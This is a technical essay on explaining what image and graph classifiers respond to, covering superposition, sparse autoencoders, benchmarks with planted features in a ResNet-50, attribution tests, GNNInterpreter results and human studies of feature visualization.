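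The classifier gave the stacked image for "Alaskan malamute" a probability of only 14% for that class and 37% for "Eskimo dog", so the six patterns described sled dogs in general. When Herdt and Otero Baguer looked instead for patterns that distinguish malamutes from Siberian huskies, the malamute probability rose to 50%. A group can therefore be typical of a class without explaining why the classifier chooses that class over a similar one.

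### From groups to units

The class score is a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer, so different features can enter it through different units. Suppose one unit responds to birds and has a weight of 5, and another responds to feeders and has a weight of 3. The score is then

5 × bird + 3 × feeder

A single unit with a weight of 5 and an activation of bird + 0.6 × feeder would produce the same score. Both networks have the same two features, but only the first has a separate unit for each.

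This affects methods that group photographs by their units. In the first network, bird photographs have their relevance in one unit and feeder photographs in the other, so the two kinds separate easily. In the second network, all the relevance is in the same unit for both kinds, so grouping by units in this layer would not separate them. Grouping by units in an earlier layer might still work, and so might grouping by pixel heatmaps if the bird and the feeder appear in different places.

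Some units respond to several kinds of object. *Feature Visualization*, published in Distill, describes a unit in GoogLeNet that responds to cats, foxes and cars. Olah and his co-authors suggest that single units are not necessarily the right pieces for understanding a network. A common explanation, called superposition, is that a network may represent more features than it has units, so many features have to share units.

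A mixed unit does not necessarily lead to a mixed class score. Suppose one unit's activation is cat + car and another's is cat alone. A car class with a weight of 1 for the first unit and −1 for the second has the score

(cat + car) − cat = car

so cats have no effect on it. Someone who looked only at the first unit might wrongly conclude that the classifier uses cats to recognise cars.

ResNet-50 has only 2,048 units in its last hidden layer for 1,000 classes, so sharing units between classes is hard to avoid. Neuhaus and colleagues note that an earlier study had classified some units as responding to the object itself for one class and to a shortcut for another, although the images looked quite different. *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) proposes a training method that discourages such sharing by giving each class its own block of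 units. In ResNet-50, each block would have only two units, so a class with three features would still have to combine some of them. The method allows a unit to respond to several properties of its own class.

### The 2026 evidence on neurons

Researchers have recently disputed how many of these units, also called neurons, are mixed. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that individual neurons are mostly understandable. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. In November, Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

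Cammarata's estimate comes from a language model, and the share could be quite different in an image classifier. It also depends on the way of counting, since a neuron that does one job when its activation is positive and another when it is negative can still count as clean on each side. ResNet-50 uses ReLU units, which never have negative outputs, so a unit that responds to both cats and cars must respond to both with positive outputs.

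The Anthropic finding is compatible with the GoogLeNet unit. A unit can respond to a cat in one photograph and a car in another without responding to both at once. In an explanation of the car class alone, such a unit may even appear to respond only to cars, because most photographs of cars contain no cats. Its response to both would matter for unusual photographs, which are often the ones that reveal a shortcut.

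*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from vision models. The researchers ran the same images through two separately trained models and paired neurons that were each other's closest match by activation correlation. They interpret each pair as a neuron that the two models share. In larger models, the shared neurons became more selective, while the others remained less selective.

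The number of shared neurons grew more slowly than the total number of neurons, roughly in proportion to the total raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons would have about four times as many shared ones, so the shared fraction would fall by about 60%. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend, so training must produce most of the matches.

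Both views may therefore be partly right, with clean neurons alongside a larger number of mixed ones. But Dravid and colleagues studied vision models that learned from images with captions or from images alone, and one type that generated images, rather than ordinary classifiers trained on labels. The results make it plausible that an image classifier also has both kinds of neuron, but they do not show which kind carries the features of a particular class.

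### Splitting a class with a sparse autoencoder

If single units are the wrong pieces, the directions that a sparse autoencoder learns may be better ones. Because it rebuilds each pattern of activations from a few of these directions, applying it to the last hidden layer of a classifier would also split the class score. If f₁, f₂ and so on are the strengths of the directions d₁, d₂ and so on, and w is the list of weights for the class, then

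score ≈ f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + … + constant

The formula is approximate because the autoencoder does not reconstruct the activations perfectly. Unlike principal components, the directions need not be at right angles, and there can be more of them than units. The autoencoder can therefore separate features that share units.

The autoencoder can also learn more directions than there are features. In the earlier network with one unit for birds and one for feeders, a photograph of a bird has activations of (1, 0), a photograph of a feeder has (0, 1), and a photograph of both has (1, 1). The autoencoder can describe the third photograph using the bird and feeder directions, each with a strength of 1. Or it can learn a third direction, (0.71, 0.71), and use that alone with a strength of 1.41. Training rewards descriptions with few active directions and a small total strength, so it favours the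 third direction if such photographs are common.

The list would then contain "bird", "feeder" and "bird at a feeder", which contribute 5, 3 and 8 to the score. The third is a facet that combines the other two features. Removing the "bird" direction from a photograph of a bird at a feeder would change nothing, because that direction is not active there. Someone could easily conclude that the bird does not affect this photograph's score, although removing the bird itself would lower the score from 8 to 3.

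In repeated runs on language models, many directions did not reappear when only the autoencoder's seed changed, which is another reason for caution. Directions may also span several classes. For example, one direction in a diffusion model responded to diagonal compositions regardless of subject.

A model may also need several directions to represent one kind of object. *Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes a newer method that represents rabbits in vision models by a small group of dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another. This is weaker evidence than a published experiment, but it fits the results of the grouping methods. A feature like "rabbit" may have parts that vary separately, and the ears and the face count as two features only if each can change the class score without the other.

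## Tests of explanation methods against known answers

Nobody has a complete list of the features an ordinary classifier uses, so when an explanation method misses one, the mistake usually goes unnoticed. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a feature in a network. They then know at least one correct answer and can count how often a method finds it.

### Twelve planted features

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tests explanation methods on a ResNet-50 with twelve planted features. Each feature makes the network give a particular ImageNet label to pictures that don't show that class. Planting them lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs by only 2.9 percentage points, so each class presumably kept its ordinary features.

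| Kind of feature | Planted feature and the label it produces | How often the label appears |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | smiley face: bullfrog; clownfish: albatross; green star on a wallet: orangutan; strawberry on a red wolf: goose | 92–98% |
| Style of the whole picture | jaguar: vizsla; elephant skin: ice cream; jelly beans on a piggy bank: ruler; wood grain on a ladle: capuchin | 82–100% |
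| Object in the scene | fork: cicada; apple: bucket; sandwich: mobile phone; doughnut: spoonbill | 31–43% |

Four of the twelve are conjunctive. The green star, for example, produces the label "orangutan" only in a picture of a wallet.

In the easier of two tests, the methods could use photographs that contained the planted patches. Casper and colleagues ran 16 attribution methods on 100 such photographs and measured how well each heatmap matched the true position of the patch. Most of the methods struggled to beat an edge detector, which marks the outlines in a picture without using the classifier. Only occlusion, which covers one small region at a time and measures how the output changes, beat it consistently, both on the ResNet-50 and on a VGG-19 with the same patches. But occlusion can miss features that are each enough for the label, since covering one changes nothing while another is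 visible.

In the harder test, the methods had to produce the planted feature without seeing a picture of it. Casper and colleagues compared nine methods:

- Four used activation maximisation, either for the class score or for ten internal units that raise it. For each target, one version built the picture from waves and another used a small pattern-drawing network.
- TABOR reconstructs a planted feature under penalties on its size.
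- One method optimised a patch that changes the label when someone pastes it into other photographs.
- Two methods produced such patches with an image generator.
- SNAFUE looked for real images that produce internal activations similar to those of the generated patches.

For each planted feature, every method produced 100 images, and the researchers kept the ten that scored highest on the method's own objective. If a class has several features and one raises the score more than the others, the ten best images may all show that feature.

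The researchers then asked 1,000 people to identify the features. Each method had its own group of 100 people, and another group saw the images from all nine methods together. For each planted feature, people chose from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Some of the options were similar in colour or meaning to the right answer.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best method helped people find the planted features 49% of the time. Some of those answers must have been lucky guesses. If everyone who failed to recognise a feature guessed at random, people recognised the features about 42% of the time.

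SNAFUE, the two generator methods, and the version of activation maximisation that used a pattern-drawing network for the class score did best on average. TABOR and the two wave-based versions showed no convincing success. Pictures for internal units were less useful than pictures for the class score, probably because several units recognise a feature together and each also responds to other things. No method worked for styles. People sometimes picked the right style after seeing TABOR's images, but these looked like random noise, and Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise resembled the right option more than the others.

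In a smaller experiment, the researchers added the four planted patches to the collection of real images that SNAFUE searches. SNAFUE returned the correct patch among its top ten images in only two of the four cases.

### Four secret features

The 2024 competition used the same network, which also had four planted objects that the organisers had kept secret. Five entries tried to identify them, with no restriction on method.

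| Secret feature | Label it produces | How often the label appears | Correct guesses out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | lawn mower | 24% | 5 |
| Carrot | drum | 32% | 3 |
| Chair | coho salmon | 18% | 4 |
| Potted plant | punching bag | 40% | 3 |

Fifteen of the 20 guesses were right, and two entries identified all four objects. This is much better than the survey results, but the tasks are not comparable because the entrants were researchers who could examine the network in any way, while survey participants saw ten images and chose an answer. Yun and colleagues, who made one of the two perfect entries, also beat the survey's earlier record of 49%.

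The competition report also helps explain why some methods miss a second feature. Tagade and Rumbelow entered a form of activation maximisation that rewards pictures for being different from one another. They found that maximising the class score alone tended to hide the planted features behind stronger ones the network had learned in ordinary training. Changing the objective helped, but their method still found only three of the four secret objects. They guessed that the fourth, a potted plant, was a Christmas tree.

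Other entries discounted the ordinary features of the class. Moore and colleagues and Yun and colleagues both penalised images that resembled the class itself. Nicolson, whose entry was also perfect, compared the network with a normal ImageNet classifier. For each word in a long list, the method estimates how strongly the class score would respond if the internal activations moved towards the concept the word describes. It then ranks the words by the difference between the two networks' estimates.

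This comparison works well for planted features because the normal network does not have them. It would be less useful for a shortcut like the hummingbird feeder, since another network trained on the same photographs has probably learned it too.

Nguyen used SNAFUE and guessed boxing gloves for "punching bag". The organisers counted this as a mistake because they had asked for the planted object, but the guess may have been partly right. Gloves and punching bags often appear together in photographs, so the network may well respond to gloves. When a method misses the planted feature in a benchmark like this, the other features it found may still be real.

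### Features that are known to be unused

To count false alarms, researchers need features that they know have no effect. Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, made such features with the classifier itself. They started from an image of random noise, left the classifier unchanged, and optimised two patches in the image until the class score S behaved as they wanted. For an unused patch u next to a used patch v, they required

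S(u and v) = S(v) and S(u) = S(neither)

so adding u never changes the score. In another experiment, they required

S(u and v) = S(u) = S(v)

which is the disjunctive rule. A good heatmap should ignore u in the first experiment and mark both patches in the second.

| Method | How it works | Credit given to the unused patch (lower is better) | Correlation between the credit given to two sufficient patches (higher is better) |
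|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal Perturbation | finds the smallest region that keeps the prediction | 0.05 | −0.68 |
| GradCAM | combines activations and gradients in a late layer | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| IBA | adds noise to internal activations and keeps what the prediction needs | 0.21 | −0.22 |
| Integrated Gradients | adds up gradients between a reference image and the real one | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Guided Backpropagation | passes a modified gradient back to the pixels | 0.70 | 0.70 |
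| DeepSHAP | approximates SHAP layer by layer | 1.03 | 0.22 |

Extremal Perturbation was the best at ignoring the unused patch and the worst at showing both sufficient ones, because it looks for the smallest region that keeps the prediction, and that region needs only one of the two patches. Someone who saw its heatmap would have no reason to suspect a second feature. Guided Backpropagation did best on the second experiment, but probably because it marks whatever is in the picture, since it also marked the unused patch. Of these six methods, GradCAM seems to be the best compromise, although its maps are coarse.

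Khakzar and colleagues describe the first measure as the unused patch's share of all the credit. A value of about 1 would then mean that the used patch got almost none, which does not fit their remark that such methods seem to mark every feature. The measure makes more sense as the ratio of the unused patch's credit to the used patch's, where 1 means equal credit. The second measure can be low even when a method treats both patches fairly. For example, if each patch always gets about 50 points, with small, unrelated random variations, the correlation is zero.

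The images are also mostly noise, and the optimisation satisfies the conditions on S only approximately. The experiment is more useful for finding methods that fail in a simple case than for predicting how well methods work on photographs.

### An explanation that was wrong and scored 1

A method can also produce a convincing explanation that does not match the true pattern, even when the network is almost perfectly accurate. The clearest example comes from networks that classify graphs. A graph is a set of points (nodes), some of which are joined by lines (edges). In a molecule, for example, the atoms are nodes and the chemical bonds are edges.

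*GNNInterpreter* (Wang and Shen, 2022) describes a form of activation maximisation for graph neural networks. An edge is either present or absent, so the search can't change it gradually. Instead, it adjusts the probability of each edge, then draws a graph from these probabilities.

One of their test networks had to recognise four small patterns of coloured nodes, called House, House-X, Complete-4 and Complete-5, inside larger graphs. A fifth class, "Others", contained graphs in which one of these patterns had lost an edge. The network was 99.64% accurate on new graphs of the same kind.

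For House-X, the search returned a graph that did not contain the House-X pattern, yet the network assigned it to the class with a probability of 1. The search might have exploited the network's odd reaction to unnatural graphs, the class might have had a second feature, or the network might have learned a looser rule than the intended one. The high probability did not show which explanation was correct, because the search was designed to find graphs with a high probability.

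Wang and Shen compared the explanation with the true pattern and wrote a rule for what the two shared. The orange and red nodes each need three neighbours, none of them purple, and the green and blue nodes each need four neighbours of other colours. Nine patterns fit this rule, including the true one. They attached each of the nine to the same 5,000 base graphs and ran the network on all 45,000 resulting graphs. They did the same for Complete-4, with the rule that every node needs three neighbours of other colours.

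| Attached pattern | Share of 5,000 graphs assigned to the class |
|---|---|
| True House-X | 99.8% |
| Eight other patterns that fit the House-X rule | 55–88% |
| True Complete-4 | 100% |
| Six other patterns that fit the Complete-4 rule | 59–61% |
| A seventh pattern that fits the Complete-4 rule | 0.04% |

The network accepted the eight false House-X patterns 66% of the time on average, so it had learned something looser than House-X. The ordinary test could not reveal this because its negative examples were patterns with a missing edge, which the network could reject without having learned the exact pattern.

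The predictions also revealed errors in the researchers' own rules. The House-X rule is incomplete, because the false patterns did not do as well as the true one. The Complete-4 rule is clearly incomplete too, because the network rejected the seventh pattern almost every time. Wang and Shen conclude that their analysis was correct, but the results better support calling it partly correct.

Wang and Shen suggest running the search from different random starts in case a class has several features. These runs might return several of the nine House-X patterns, each with a probability close to 1, and someone could count them as separate features. But one rule about neighbours explains most of the network's response to all nine.

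### High scores and true patterns

Das and Heindorf (2026) measure the same problem across several datasets in *Discrete Diffusion-Based Model-Level Explanation of Heterogeneous GNNs with Node Features*. They score each method on the average probability that the network assigns to the method's explanations, and on the share of the class's known patterns that appear in them.

Explanations can have a high average probability but contain few of the known patterns. On IMDB, a dataset about films, explanations from one image-style generator adapted to graphs had an average probability of 0.999 but contained only 36% of the known patterns. Das and Heindorf's own method reached 0.974 and 91%. It generates up to 1,536 realistic graphs and picks the one with the highest probability for each class, instead of changing a graph step by step to raise the score. This makes the search less likely to find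 a strange input to which the network gives a high probability.

The second mark also has a weakness, because it compares the explanation with the data and not with the network. On an artificial dataset called BA-Shapes, the explanations contained 77% of the known patterns, but the network gave them an average probability of only 0.315. Das and Heindorf attribute this to the network's strong bias towards one class. The explanations therefore showed patterns that the network often failed to recognise.

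A picture of the true House-X pattern would get a perfect score for House-X even though it leaves out the eight false patterns that the network also accepts. For real datasets such as IMDB, the "known" patterns are only groups of closely connected nodes that an algorithm found.

### The route through the network

An unnatural input may raise the class score through internal units that ordinary inputs of the class hardly use. One way to check is to compare the internal activations for the explanation with those for ordinary examples, layer by layer. Some methods build a version of this check into the search. The one by Wang and Shen maximises

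class score + μ × similarity

where the similarity is the cosine between the network's internal summary of the explanation and the average summary for training graphs of the class. The number μ sets how much this counts.

*Several Features Behind One Class* tests the effect of the similarity term on a network that predicts whether a molecule causes mutations. Molecules with more nitro groups (NO₂) are more likely to cause them, and the ordinary explanation, which uses the term, contained five of these groups. Without the term, the search found graphs with a much higher class score but no nitro groups, so the highest-scoring explanation was the least informative about real molecules.

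But comparing an explanation with the class average can give explanations of a rare feature unfairly low scores. Suppose 85% of hummingbird photographs produce internal activations of (1, 0) because of the bird, and the other 15% produce (0, 1) because of a feeder. The average is (0.85, 0.15). An image of a bird has a similarity of 0.98 to this average, while an image of a feeder has only 0.17, even if it activates the network exactly as real photographs of feeders do. Comparing each explanation with the ordinary examples it most resembles would be fairer.

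Tagade and Rumbelow tried to keep the internal activations natural in a different way. They penalised the picture's appearance only weakly, so that the search would reflect what the network had learned rather than what people expect to see. As a result, people may find the pictures harder to recognise.

### Predictions by people

If a set of pictures explains what a unit responds to, people who see them should be able to predict its response to a new photograph. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this for channels in GoogLeNet. Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it very little. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more.

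In the first experiment, ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic pictures and 92% with real photographs. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. Without any pictures, they did little better than guessing. Synthetic pictures therefore carry information about a channel, but real photographs, the simplest alternative, carried more.

The second experiment, with 23 participants, gave a similar result for photographs (91%) but only 72% for synthetic pictures. It also tested how much a larger set helps:

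| Pictures shown | Synthetic | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One that strongly activates the channel | 64% | 73% |
| Nine that strongly activate it and nine that barely do | 72% | 91% |

A larger set of examples should help when a channel responds to several kinds of picture. Suppose there are two equally common kinds, and people recognise a match but guess when they don't see one. With one example, they would be right 75% of the time. With nine random examples, they would be right almost every time, because all nine would be of the wrong kind only 1 time in 512. Real photographs gained more from the larger set than synthetic pictures, perhaps because the photographs covered more kinds. But the larger set also included pictures that barely activated the channel, so the gain may have come from those.

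Variety can also make the task harder, because a diverse set of pictures may contain the right answer without making it easy to find. When Borowski and colleagues looked at the most difficult channels, the pictures seemed to be diverse, to show nothing people have a name for, or to contain conflicting hints about what mattered.

Defenders of synthetic pictures can object that this test favours photographs, since the new pictures were photographs too. They can also argue that an optimised picture might contain only the part a unit responds to, whereas photographs can't show, for example, whether a unit responds to dogs' eyes or dogs' faces, because the two nearly always appear together.

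Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this second claim. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and covered part of each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. People had to choose the copy with the higher activation. Each of five groups of 50 people saw a different kind of help.

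| Help | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine diverse synthetic pictures | 67% |
| Nine photographs, photographs with all but the important part blurred, or a mixture of photographs and synthetic pictures | 66–67% |

Every kind of picture helped a little, and the diverse synthetic pictures had no clear advantage. Choosing the copy in which the main object was still visible gave 63% accuracy. The two lead researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the other participants, so carelessness does not explain the low scores.

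The square is large enough that it may cover both an eye and half of the face around it, and the test then cannot separate their effects. People also did better when the activations of the two copies differed more, so some of the questions may have been hard with any explanation. Still, the test could have shown the advantage that defenders of synthetic pictures expect, and it did not.

There is also a mathematical limit to what the best pictures can reveal. As Zimmermann and colleagues point out, knowing where a function is highest does not generally tell you the whole function. Suppose the amounts of bird and feeder in an image each range from 0 to 1. The scores

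bird and max(bird, 0.7 × feeder)

both have a highest value of 1, which an image of a bird without a feeder reaches in either case. Yet a photograph of a feeder alone scores 0 in the first case and 0.7 in the second. No amount of improvement to the highest-scoring picture can tell these two classifiers apart. A search for weaker peaks could find the feeder, and so could a photograph of one.

### Tests for a claimed feature

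An explanation can suggest a feature, but evidence that a classifier uses it has to come from inputs that played no part in finding it. The claim should predict how the score changes on these inputs. Some should be near misses, which contain most of the feature but should not have its effect if the claim is right. The seventh Complete-4 pattern was useful because the network should have accepted it under Wang and Shen's rule, but did not.

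Removing the feature from an input should also lower the score. With a disjunctive rule, however, the score can stay high after the removal of a feature the network uses, because the other feature is still present. Researchers therefore need to test each feature alone and together with the others.

Finally, the feature has to occur in ordinary data, or it can't explain ordinary labels. The smiley face makes the network choose "bullfrog" in 96% of pictures, so it would easily pass the first two tests, but photographs of bullfrogs don't normally contain one. The five nitro groups are a less obvious case. When Wang and Shen attached different numbers of these groups to random graphs, the network predicted "mutagen" for 93% of graphs with five groups but only 3.5% of graphs with one. Five groups contain 15 atoms, and the average molecule in the dataset has about 18, so the explanation shows a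 real feature in an amount that few of these molecules can contain.

The hummingbird feeder comes close to passing all three tests. Feeders appear in ordinary photographs of hummingbirds, and classifiers labeled new photographs of feeders without birds as hummingbirds. The evidence from removal is less direct, because Neuhaus and colleagues subtracted a component of the score instead of editing photographs, and that component also responded to red flowers. Painting out the feeder, and separately the flowers, in photographs with and without a bird would show how much each adds to the score.
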